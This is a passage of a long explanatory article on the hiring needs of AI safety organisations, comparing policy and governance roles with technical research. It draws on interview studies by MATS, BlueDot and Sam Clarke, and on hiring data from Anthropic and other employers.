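# Hiring needs in AI safety: policy and governance roles compared with technical work

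## Organisations, kinds of work and the meanings of "hiring need"

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. Much of it is technical research and engineering on AI systems, such as evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and safer training methods. AI governance is the part that covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. Both depend on generalists, the field's term for people who handle operations, programme management, recruiting, leadership and field-building (attracting and training new people).

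AI safety organisations have complained for years that they cannot find the staff they want, and career advisers, training programmes and donors act on those complaints. It is hard to tell whether the shortage is worse in governance or in technical work, partly because there is less evidence on governance. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviewed about three years of writing on the subject and found "close to zero" public information on what governance organisations need. The comparison is also difficult because employers differ a great deal, "research" and "policy" each cover several jobs, and "hiring need" can mean at least five different things.

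### The employers

The best-known employers are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They hire people to research alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend), run evaluations, protect models from theft, write the company's safety rules and deal with governments. In November 2026 the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those counts combine safety, policy and security roles, so they don't show what share were in governance.

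Technical nonprofits do related research outside the companies. Redwood Research explores alignment methods, Apollo Research looks for deception in advanced models, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what models can do. These groups mainly want researchers and engineers, plus people to manage them. Technical and governance employers overlap here. The 80,000 Hours career review *Technical governance* (2026) classes METR as a third-party auditor, one of the private bodies that governments can rely on to check that companies follow the rules.

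Think tanks and governance research groups study policy problems and take their findings to officials. They include the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the RAND Corporation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Advocacy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Secure AI Project press for particular policies and need staff who can persuade legislators or the public. Some of them recruit on a small scale; on the same November list, Encode had two open roles and the Secure AI Project had none.

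Government bodies hire both policy and technical specialists. The UK AI Security Institute, the European Commission's AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation all work on frontier models, and the US center tests models for national-security risks and develops standards for measuring them. Ministries, regulators and legislatures also hire. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* (2026), most federal roles require US citizenship and regular presence in Washington, some need a security clearance, and past donations to one party can rule a person out of many jobs with the other.

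Funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy employ grantmakers, who judge proposals and decide which organisations get money. Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder, which is relevant when 80,000 Hours describes a career as short of people.

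All of these employers need generalists. They can usually recruit people from outside the field for what Zurek calls "hard ops", such as finance and legal work, but they tend to want someone who already knows the field for programme or talent management.

### What policy and governance staff do

Governance researchers study how AI is likely to develop and how institutions could respond. CSET began studying export controls on AI in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about the technology. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* (2026), CSET researchers later testified to Congress on how useful hardware controls might be. A typical task is to assess whether such a control would work, before any government has asked.

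Policy development starts closer to a decision and means working out a concrete proposal for what a government or company should do, and how. For example, even if a legislature already agrees that developers must test their most capable models before release, somebody still has to propose which models the rule covers, which tests count, who sees the results and what happens if a model fails. 80,000 Hours thinks that in many cases this part of the work, including drafting robust language and getting it past rival agencies, is a bigger bottleneck than a lack of good ideas.

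Political engagement is the effort to get a policy adopted. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* describes this work as building relationships with decision makers, supporting or opposing bills and organising grassroots campaigns. For example, someone in this role might brief a senator's staff before a committee vote. *AI safety advocacy*, from the training nonprofit BlueDot Impact, defines "advocacy" more broadly, as any activity meant to influence decisions in political, economic and social institutions, including public education and writing policy recommendations. A head count using that definition would include a good part of policy development and make advocacy look far better staffed than a count of lobbyists and campaigners would.

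In companies, policy and compliance staff turn laws and the firm's own commitments into procedures. For example, they might write the rule that specifies which test results must halt a release and who can override it.

Technical governance work applies technical knowledge to governance questions. The US chip export restrictions of October 2022 show why it is needed. They covered chips above a performance threshold. Within months, according to 80,000 Hours, Nvidia had a chip on the market for Chinese customers with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. The technical governance task is to find a definition that manufacturers cannot sidestep so easily. Others in the field build tools. *Building technology to drive AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends automated evaluations and audit methods based on secure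 hardware or cryptographic proofs, which could let an inspector check a company's claims without exposing its trade secrets.

Jobs often span these divisions. An advertisement for a "Technical Governance Researcher" on the *Opportunities Board* (2026), a listing site for jobs and courses, offered $120,000 to $200,000 for a mix of technical analysis, policy design and stakeholder engagement. People also move between policy and technical roles. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*

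### Why "research" does not mean "technical"

Plenty of research in this field involves no work on AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI studies legal questions. GovAI's 2026 advertisement for a research fellow described the job as independent governance research to inform policy and industry. 80,000 Hours says aspiring policy researchers need technical AI research skills if their topic is technical, but that many roles do not require even quantitative ability. It gives more weight to choosing important questions, writing clearly and making decisions with limited information.

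Jobs described as technical can also include work other than technical research. A security engineer who guards a lab's models does technical work but may never do research. One duty listed in the advertisement for a technical governance researcher was analysing AI policies, standards and governance proposals, which either a lawyer or a programmer might do.

Zurek found that many pieces on hiring never define "research". She generally took it to mean technical research but warned that some figures may include legal or policy work. Some advertisements on job boards are also tagged as both research and policy. So when employers report a shortage of researchers, some of it may be in policy or legal work, depending on what they were asked.

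### Five meanings of "need"

In 2015 80,000 Hours began to promote the idea that important causes suffer from "talent gaps". It partially retracted this in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018), which mainly argued that fields almost always lack people with particular combinations of skills, rather than talent in general. The rarer the combination, the less likely it is that any given talented person can help. For AI, the article listed machine-learning researchers, operations staff, strategy and policy researchers, and people with the standing to take influential government jobs. Even when the kind of person is specified, "we need more of these people" remains ambiguous.

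"Hiring need" can mean that employers have many vacancies they are trying to fill at a given moment. This kind of need is the easiest to count, but the count is a poor measure of scarcity, because a big employer with ordinary turnover always has vacancies and may fill all of them within weeks.

A hiring need can also mean that vacancies are hard to fill, which official statisticians measure separately from the number of vacancies. The UK Government's *Employer Skills Survey 2024 UK report* estimates, from interviews with 22,712 employers, that there were 938,800 vacancies nationwide. Employers described 37% of these as hard to fill. Skill-shortage vacancies, which are hard to fill because applicants lack the skills, qualifications or experience for the job, made up 27% of all vacancies. The occupation in greatest need depends on the measure. Associate professionals, a class that includes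 technicians, had the most vacancies relative to employment. Professionals had the largest number of skill-shortage vacancies, at 51,800. Skilled trades, such as electricians and chefs, had the highest proportion of vacancies caused by skill shortages, at 48%, compared with 29% for professionals.

The survey report points out that a post can be hard to fill even when people with the right skills exist, because they may not want the job. Employers blamed poor pay or conditions for 22% of their hard-to-fill vacancies. In technical governance, 80,000 Hours asserts that far more roles are open than there are people qualified to fill them, but it gives no figure for either. It also says that these roles pay much less than the same skills earn in industry, and that the gap widens with seniority. Some of the shortage may therefore be a shortage of people willing to take the pay cut. Raising pay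 to attract someone can be expensive because colleagues expect the same raise. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an employer with ten equally paid staff who raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract one more person, and so in effect pays double for that person.

A job that is hard for an employer to fill can also be hard for applicants to get. Zurek has heard of many generalist openings that draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Employers and applicants then both accurately report a bad experience.

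"Hiring need" can also mean the value of one more hire to the employer. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* defines this as the extra good the organisation can do with the person, minus salary, management time and other costs. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone else, the value that person would have added is also subtracted. Small differences in candidates' output can therefore become large differences in their value to the employer. If three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would use $100,000 of a manager's time, they would add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate would produce 36% more than the runner-up but add five times as much value. An employer may also value a recent hire highly without wanting to recruit, because keeping someone already trained saves it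 from running another hiring round.

The value of one more hire to the field is a separate quantity. It depends on what the person would otherwise have done, so an organisation that hires someone from another organisation in the field may gain a lot while the field gains nothing. The value can also be high where no vacancy exists. BlueDot talked to about 30 people, mostly in the UK, and concluded that too few people do public-facing advocacy. That is a judgement about what the field should have, and it would hold even if no advocacy group had the money to hire.

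Finally, "hiring need" can mean expected future demand. 80,000 Hours points out that employers usually talk about the coming year, while a student choosing a degree has to think 5 to 20 years ahead. In 2018, it had recently seen some posts go from hard to fill to oversubscribed within about two years.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, Employer A has ten research vacancies and forty qualified applicants, while Employer B has two policy vacancies and one qualified applicant. The units of value used below are also made up.

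A has five times as many vacancies as B, but B has far more trouble filling its own. A can choose among four qualified people for each post, while B will leave at least one post unfilled.

Suppose a filled post at either employer yields 10 units of value a year after costs. If A loses one of its chosen ten, the eleventh-best applicant takes the post and yields 9, so the lost hire was worth 1 unit to A. If B loses its only candidate, the post stays empty and B loses all 10. B's hire can still be worth less than A's to the field as a whole. Suppose B's candidate now drafts AI rules in a ministry, doing work worth 12 units that nobody else would take over, and A's recruit comes from a bank. The field then loses 2 units from the move to B and gains 1 from the move to A. For future needs, suppose A expects software to take over some of its research and plans for four vacancies in three years'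 time, while B expects new laws and plans for eight.

| Meaning of "need" | A (research) | B (policy) | Greater need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vacancies | 10 | 2 | A |
| Qualified applicants per vacancy | 4 | 0.5 | B |
| Value of one hire to the employer | 1 | 10 | B |
| Value of one hire to the field | 1 | −2 | A |
| Vacancies expected in three years | 4 | 8 | B |

The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If B's candidate came from outside the field, the hire would be worth 10 units to the field and B would lead on every measure except the number of vacancies. If A decided that it could only use researchers who work without supervision, its pool of qualified applicants might fall from forty to four. A would then have 0.4 qualified applicants per vacancy and be worse off than B.

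Each kind of evidence bears on only some of these meanings. Job advertisements help to count vacancies, but only the advertised ones. Interviews with people who hire are the best guide to how hard roles are to fill, because interviewees know how many applicants met the standard and why the rest fell short. Surveys of leaders collect opinions about the value of hires and about future demand. Counts of staff, training places and applicants describe the supply of people and the competition among them. Most career advice uses "hiring need" to mean value to the field, which nobody measures directly. Estimates of it depend on someone's judgement of what the field lacks.

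## Interviews with people who hire technical researchers

The most detailed interviews with technical employers come from MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, usually for about ten weeks. MATS interviewed employers in early 2024 and again in late 2025 to learn which applicants to accept and how to train them. Both rounds therefore produced descriptions of the people employers want and very few numbers.

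### The 2024 study

*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues, reports on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, social scientists, strategists and policy experts. Each interview lasted 30 to 120 minutes. The project began as a check on the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders. The team found this partly true, mostly for medium-sized organisations, but even there people skills often mattered more than research insight.

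The paper presents its results as a consensus and doesn't include the number of interviewees who held each view, so a reader can't tell whether a finding came from three people or from twenty. It leaves governance organisations out of the analysis because there was too little data on them.

They sorted researchers into three types, which people in the field still use.

Connectors develop new ideas about how AI could become dangerous or how to make it safe, and work out which experiments would test those ideas. They spend much of their time reading and arguing with other researchers, which interviewees thought was the only way to get good at this. Examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Connectors often take a long time to produce anything useful, and inexperienced ones tend to contribute little. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" hire,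 said that plenty of such people were around and that many of their ideas weren't very good.

Iterators run a lot of experiments within an existing line of research. They write code, run a test and use the result to choose the next test as quickly as possible. Ethan Perez is the main example. Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, later suggested to Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, that training so many iterators was like training paralegals instead of lawyers. Kidd disagreed, saying that iterators come up with their own hypotheses and need good judgement about which ones to test, as he had done as a doctoral student in physics, working within established theories. Haimes replied that one or two MATS alumni he had dealt with were strong technically but weak in these areas.

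Amplifiers help other people do more research. They manage staff and projects, sort out problems between teams and explain the work to outsiders, and they know enough to follow a technical discussion. Kidd compares them to technical programme managers in software companies and distinguishes them from operations staff, who usually have less research or engineering experience. MATS hires only 2–3% of applicants for its operations jobs, but most of those applicants could not do an amplifier's job, so the low rate doesn't show that amplifiers are plentiful.

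### Needs by type and size of organisation

yams and colleagues ranked the types for four settings, measuring size in full-time equivalents.

| Setting | Higher priority | Lower priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
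| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Lab teams had a long backlog of experiments to run and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They wanted experienced iterators who could design and run a series of tests without much help. They set a very high bar for programming because a weak developer can easily get lost in a lab's huge codebase.

Small organisations wanted iterators for a different reason. A connector has usually founded the organisation to pursue one idea and needs people to test it, so a second connector with another idea is of little use. Academics also mostly wanted iterators, but valued connectors more than the labs or small organisations did. They were keen on research that links today's models to older work on AI.

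The ranking for independent research has the weakest support. Funders told the interviewers that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established research directions. Their preference for iterators is an inference from those comments. No employer was trying to fill a post, so the finding is about what funders will pay for.

One commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is only partly right. The study can't show that the field has enough connectors, because a new one might be most useful as the founder of a new organisation, but it can still show that connectors will struggle to find jobs. The study's team replied that they had deliberately said little about founders.

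### Why managers become scarce at around 20 staff

Organisations with fewer than 10 staff seldom wanted an amplifier, because they had little money and the founders could usually manage everyone themselves. Organisations approaching 20 staff had a strong need for people to manage researchers and projects.

The first author estimated that one manager lets an organization take on 5 to 10 more researchers. At that rate, a founder can just about supervise a team of eight, but a team of 20 needs two to four managers. A founder who tries to manage all 20 alone has no time left for research.

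These organisations already had someone to set the research direction. Several interviewees had also noticed that people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they looked for people skills and some familiarity with AI safety instead.

The shortage of amplifiers is a little odd because, according to the paper, they are in good supply in the wider labour market, and AI safety organisations often hire them successfully from outside the field. Yet too few were arriving from outside or moving up from technical jobs. This may be partly because people don't want the work. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck and says that people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. Kidd told Haimes that when MATS operations staff mentioned their jobs at AI safety offices,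 they had seen people's faces fall.

About 18 months after the study, Kidd still called amplifiers the dominant hiring need at organisations with 10 to 30 staff. The 80,000 Hours article came out of a conversation with Kidd, so it adds little independent support. However, 80,000 Hours says other leaders have told it similar things.

In a comment on the study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking for labs. The team had said in April 2024 that managers were its most important hire, because a lack of management capacity would probably limit its growth. It had struggled to find anyone who had worked in a research or engineering environment, liked managing people and was enthusiastic about the team's research. The commenter also thought the study undervalued research engineers, without whom one of the team's main papers would have been impossible.

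The first author replied that this didn't contradict the findings. If one manager makes room for 5 to 10 iterators, a lab that is short of both will need far more iterators. Many interviewees had asked for about 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors. The first author also estimated that a manager is responsible for about half of a team's output, and so is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. This assumes that the organisation could not have hired the team without the manager and can find the researchers afterwards. Many organisations can also promote a manager from within.

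The two sides meant different things by "need". By the first author's figures, 10 amplifiers would be worth as much as 25 to 50 iterators, even though the employer wants five times as many iterators as amplifiers. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to how many people of each type MATS should train, but a poor one to which single hire would help a lab most. The Anthropic team had direct knowledge of which hire would help its own work most.

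### The shortage of supervisors

John Teichman of MATS conducted the second round, which consisted of 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees were mostly team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers. MATS chose their organisations based on its own knowledge of the field. These included labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical work, and a smaller number were about governance.

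Teichman did all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report, which he describes as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. Having one interviewer makes the answers easier to compare, but one person's judgement shaped every finding. MATS also has an interest in the results, since some of them support the case for programmes like its own.

The main technical finding was that organisations have too few senior people to supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many people before the quality of supervision drops, even if there is money to hire more. Suppose an organisation has four senior researchers, each supervising three juniors. A thirteenth junior would either go without supervision or reduce the amount the other twelve get. A new hire who can work alone adds to the organisation's output without taking supervision away from the juniors,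 and one who can also supervise makes room for three more juniors.

Employers therefore become extremely selective. They look for people who can set their own research agenda and contribute almost immediately, and they turn away promising juniors they might otherwise have trained. Some larger organisations did have enough supervisors to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

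BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports much the same demand from organisations with fewer than 50 staff. The hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. An engineer might need to turn a vague request into a working system, while a research lead needed to take a project from the first question to publication. The managers cared less about experience in AI safety than about a record of excellent work and serious concern about AI risk. The interviews covered policy and communications as well as research, and BlueDot uses the results to promote its own course. Still, its account makes it less likely that the demand for independence comes only from the people MATS chose to interview.

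### How employers decide whom to trust

Employers want strong evidence about candidates because a bad hire uses up supervision they can't spare. According to MATS, the best evidence is having worked with someone directly, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who has. Employers give this more weight than qualifications, interviews or even publications. They learn little from ordinary academic references because, according to one complaint, every professor calls their students brilliant.

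Fellowships are useful to employers partly because a mentor can watch someone work for months. Some interviewees thought even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Several of the proposals would make it easier to recognise good candidates without making anyone more skilled. If they worked, that would suggest that some of the shortage exists because employers have trouble identifying good candidates who are already available.

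This way of hiring favours people who already have contacts in the field. A capable engineer from another industry may have no former colleague whose opinion an AI safety employer trusts. Google DeepMind's safety team has a more open process. Farquhar and Shah (2026) explain in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that applicants send a CV and a short note, then go through a screening interview, about four longer interviews and a final round to match them with a team. They say it is hard to judge from a CV alone whether someone shares the team's concerns, so they ask people without relevant experience to explain why they want to change fields.

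Employers considered research taste the most important skill and the hardest to develop. It is the ability to pick promising questions, keep projects to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. Taste matters more when supervisors are scarce, because researchers who lack it need more supervision.

MATS tries to test for taste partway through its programme. Fellows write a research plan explaining the danger they want to address and how their project would help. Kidd told Haimes that MATS uses the plan to help decide who gets an extension and whom to recommend to employers. One mentor, Neel Nanda, gives applicants a task of about ten hours in which they come up with their own hypotheses. Kidd thinks selection affects the quality of MATS researchers more than training does. If so, it will be hard to relieve the shortage just by adding training places.

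### Research and production jobs at the labs

Frontier labs have two kinds of technical safety job. Researchers test new ideas for making models safer. Production engineers build the successful ideas into the models that customers use. They must reduce harmful answers without making the models worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right.

According to the MATS interviews, people can't learn this production work outside a frontier lab, and it requires senior software engineering skills that usually come from years in industry. Labs mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. An outsider from a fellowship has a better chance of getting a research job, especially with a specialty such as evaluating language models. A lab can therefore need many more safety engineers without creating many openings for people in the AI safety field.

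The division is less strict on some teams. Farquhar and Shah treat all their openings as one role, "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards research. Some of the jobs don't require an experienced researcher, but every researcher has to be a fairly skilled engineer. They also expect to spend a growing share of their effort on putting research into practice, which would increase the need for people who can do both research and engineering.

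### From running experiments to choosing and checking them

To run an experiment, researchers choose a question, design a test, write and run the code, check the result and decide what to do next. AI agents can increasingly write and run the code, so a team can run many more experiments. It still needs people to choose the useful ones and notice when a result is wrong.

The people Teichman interviewed for MATS said that the use of AI coding agents already favoured senior engineers. Experienced engineers could see when an agent had designed a program badly and tell it what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and someone later had to rewrite it. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical tasks and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

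Technical organisations still wanted iterators in late 2025, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. Interviewees' predictions in 2024 had shown no consistent direction. Teichman later commented that labs were starting to look for a mix of connector and iterator, or at least for iterators with exceptional taste. He hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, and he expected his own findings to be right about the direction of change but open to revision.

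Automation may also make the shortage of supervisors worse, because agents need supervision too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention now limits how much the company's agents can usefully do. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A senior researcher can use a free hour to help a junior colleague or to check agents' work, and checking the agents' work may produce results sooner.

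That choice could lead to a shortage of supervisors later, since today's juniors are the obvious people to fill those roles. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people in depth. Some worried that relying on AI would weaken their technical skills or make them less able to supervise the AI's work.

### Junior hiring in 2026

The best evidence that a lab has shifted away from junior technical staff comes from Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues, including two Anthropic economists, used internal records, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all staff in technical departments since early 2025. Junior job advertisements fell especially sharply after December 2025.

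These figures don't show that Anthropic hired fewer juniors in total. The company tripled in size in a year, and its technical hiring kept growing. If it had made 100 technical hires in the earlier period and 300 in the later one, it would have hired 27 juniors in each. The number of juniors on its technical staff probably rose, since their share of that staff fell by only a third while the company tripled in size.

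AI probably caused at least some of the shift. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of it. The timing also fits, as Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that discussion of falling demand for juniors began inside the company in January 2026, when teams were coming to rely on Anthropic's model Claude to write code and find bugs. By August, agents in the research organisations worked 19 hours for every hour a person worked, compared with about six across the company.

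Anthropic's managers now also put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement when hiring, and less on technical expertise and implementation. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that Anthropic is hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

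All of this describes Anthropic's technical workforce as a whole, and the pattern may be different for its safety researchers. Google DeepMind's safety team gave no figures for junior hiring in its July 2026 announcement, but Farquhar and Shah said they mostly care how productive an engineer will be with strong coding agents. They allow agents in every engineering interview and expect most people who choose not to use them to fail. A junior engineer who is very good with agents might do well by that standard.

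For nonprofits, the closest evidence is AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), which counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles and most of the rest didn't indicate seniority. The count included non-technical jobs such as chief of staff. Because it covered a single day, it can't show whether nonprofits have cut junior openings. The shortage of supervisors could have kept these openings this rare for years, and showing a cut would require an earlier count from the same eight organisations.

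## Interviews with people who hire for policy and governance

Nobody has interviewed governance employers on the scale of the two MATS rounds. In a short project in 2023, Sam Clarke spoke to people hiring for AI governance at research groups, think tanks and AI labs. Zurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, calls it by far the most comprehensive public post on the subject, but warns that a lot may have changed since.

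Clarke says only that the number of interviewees was small, and names just two of the employers. Clarke also talked to two people about technical work for governance. When Clarke describes an employer as interested in some kind of person, it means the employer would probably look for such a person the next time it hired, not that it had a job open. The study therefore describes the skills employers wanted, but doesn't show how many vacancies they had or how many applicants fell short.

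### What each kind of employer wanted in 2023

Every organisation Clarke spoke to wanted people for policy development. Demand had risen because chances to get useful policies adopted had become more common, but few people could do the work.

GovAI wanted researchers who could set their own agenda and carry it out with little supervision, preferably on questions that would inform policy proposals. It also valued people who could write what Clarke calls touchstone pieces, which explain and defend an important idea well enough that others keep going back to them. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, hoped to hire people to work on the computing power used for AI, labs' internal rules, China, and US regulation of leading labs. It had just hired a research manager, and the lack of one had limited its growth. Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff had the same problem a year later, but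 one case doesn't show that it was common in governance.

Both groups looked for deep knowledge of one or two subjects that few other people know well, such as AI hardware or the Chinese AI industry. Their researchers didn't need a science degree, but they had to understand probability and statistics well enough to follow other people's quantitative work. They also had to know how far to trust different kinds of evidence. Clarke's examples of bad habits include deferring too much to experts and drawing a strong conclusion from a single game-theory model.

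Think tanks wanted people who would choose a policy, plan how a government could carry it out and then get the process started. Speed matters more here because an official may suddenly want advice on a decision due next week, and a careful paper that arrives in three months would be too late to help. Clarke thought researchers close to government were best used on concrete proposals, while academics and independent researchers were better placed to study more basic questions.

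Labs were looking for some people to develop the company's own policy and others to win support for it internally. The second role takes strong social skills and a good understanding of who really makes the decisions. For example, if the governance staff want a model held back until its safety tests are finished, somebody has to talk to the product team, find out how a delay would affect its work, and get an agreement that the team will still keep when the next deadline approaches.

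### Why policy development is hard to staff

Clarke attributes the shortage to policy development requiring two abilities that people rarely have together: judging whether a policy would do more good than harm, and working out what particular people in a government or company would have to do to carry it out.

Someone judging a proposal to license the training of very large AI models has to ask how much risk it would remove, whether developers would move abroad, whether it would protect big companies from competition and whether a simpler rule would do nearly as well. Someone carrying it out has to find an agency with the legal power to issue licences, decide what a company must submit and plan for a refusal that ends up in court. A researcher can be very good at judging the proposal without ever having read a statute, and an experienced official may be able to put the licence into practice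 without having had to ask whether it should exist.

People also have to choose how much detail to consider. Clarke points out that it sometimes makes sense to evaluate a whole category of policies, such as agreements to limit the spread of AI, and sometimes to ask whether a particular lab should adopt a particular testing procedure. Someone who always works at the general level will miss practical problems that can make a policy fail.

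The second ability depends on knowing how an institution works in practice as well as on paper. Clarke's study describes experience in or near the institution as very helpful but not strictly necessary.

Interviewees also told Clarke where junior researchers tended to be weak, though Clarke treats these remarks as anecdotes that apply only to some people. Many juniors were comfortable with abstract arguments but knew too few facts about how policymaking works, how developers train advanced models, or relevant law such as competition and product safety. They also lacked past cases to draw on, such as US cybersecurity regulation. Some had trouble breaking a complicated question into useful parts. Weak writing held some back too, though Clarke considers writing easier to improve than reasoning.

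Juniors could also spend too long learning who was working on what in AI governance. Many employers gave this knowledge little weight because a new hire can pick it up quickly. BlueDot, however, calls lack of context the biggest barrier for capable people entering AI safety, and its own course supplies that context. The two claims are about different people and probably different knowledge. The juniors Clarke describes had already joined the field and knew who was doing what, whereas BlueDot means experienced outsiders who have never studied AI risk.

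### Technical people for poorly defined questions

Clarke's two technical contacts saw useful work in several areas, including tests for extreme risks, information security, forecasting and AI hardware. Governance groups can hand some of this work to contractors. For example, a group can ask a hardware engineer whether a certain chip can record how long it has been running.

The greater shortage was of technical people who could take on a question that nobody had properly defined. Clarke's example is "how good will decentralised AI training get?" Decentralised training spreads the work over many sites instead of one large data centre. An engineer can't begin until someone decides what "good" means. It might mean the cost compared with training at a single site, the largest feasible model, or how easily a government could detect the training. If the policy under discussion is a register of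 large data centres, the useful question is whether a developer could train a dangerous model on sites too small to register. The researcher has to understand both the engineering and the reason for the policy to arrive at that question.

80,000 Hours describes a less demanding kind of technical job. It says people with a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington, and that experts it consulted stressed the value of connecting technical and policy discussions. Someone can do this very well without being able to settle an open question about training methods. Employers may be short of both kinds of people, but a programme that trains one kind won't necessarily produce the other.

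A second account from the same year also points to experienced specialists. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023), which drew partly on conversations with many governance experts, invited applications for career-change grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Its 12 example profiles included a hardware engineer from a company such as Nvidia, a security specialist from a big technology firm, a lawyer with experience of technology or liability law, and someone with long experience in Washington and a record of changing policy, ideally with bipartisan support. The profiles show whom a major funder wanted to attract, but not how many employers would have hired them.

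Some people who fitted the profiles on the list had no obvious way into the field. One reader who fitted the hardware profile replied that the policy world was very hard to navigate from a purely technical background. He didn't know which skills to work on or which openings to apply for, and the relevant fellowships seemed to be full of good applicants. He was told that routes into technical governance were still at an early stage.

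### Government experience as the main gap in 2025

The few governance employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 said the main skills gap was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, what regulatory tools are available or how policy gets made.

Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and find it hard to write down. A newcomer can learn from a textbook how a committee votes on a bill, but not that the vote is really settled a week earlier or which staff member to call first. According to MATS, people can't learn political timing, how to build relationships across party lines or how to get through a bureaucracy from reading alone, and they need mentors and internships in government.

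Governance staff spend much of their time explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefings. They have to get along with people who disagree with them, accept partial wins and keep going through frustrating procedures. The interviewees thought these social skills separated successful candidates from others who were just as good at analysis.

Which gap looks biggest probably depends on who applies. MATS mainly trains researchers, so its interviewees may have been thinking of people like its fellows, who know AI but have never worked in government. 80,000 Hours starts from policy organisations and finds the reverse, that most of them need more staff who can read a machine-learning paper or judge an evaluation report. According to GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, a job advertisement from autumn 2026, much of the greatest need is for experienced people, including research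 supervisors and policy advisors, who have the skills but often lack a background in AI governance and a clear route into it. All three accounts are consistent with a shortage of people who know both AI and policy. Zurek also refers to unpublished data, which other researchers can't check, that point to a need for people with combined technical and policy skills and for experienced political operators.

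GovAI mentioned research supervisors, so governance groups may have the same shortage of supervision as technical organisations, but MATS did too few governance interviews to confirm this.

John Teichman of MATS later said that many governance roles roughly fit the amplifier type. But employers wanted someone with a grounding in AI safety who could take a general idea and get a government to act on it, which is a different job from managing a research team.

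As a remedy, the interviewees proposed placing trainees inside a real policy process, for example in a congressional office, a government agency, a think tank or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI labs. They considered this far more valuable than a policy project that a trainee completes alone. Nobody has tested the two against each other, but if the missing knowledge is tacit, another written project won't teach much of it.

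Some programmes already work this way. TechCongress' *January 2026 congressional innovation fellows* lists an engineer with machine-learning experience on the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a former cryptography architect at LinkedIn in the office of Senator Ron Wyden. Other placements are open only to people who are already well established. Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* describes a Princeton fellowship that places people in federal and state agencies for a year but requires at least seven years' experience and an advanced degree.

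### BlueDot's policy lead and research lead

BlueDot turned its conversations with hiring managers into short profiles of the people they wanted to hire. The profiles combine answers from several organisations, and BlueDot calls them illustrative, so any one employer may not want everything in them. BlueDot doesn't say how many of the managers hired for policy.

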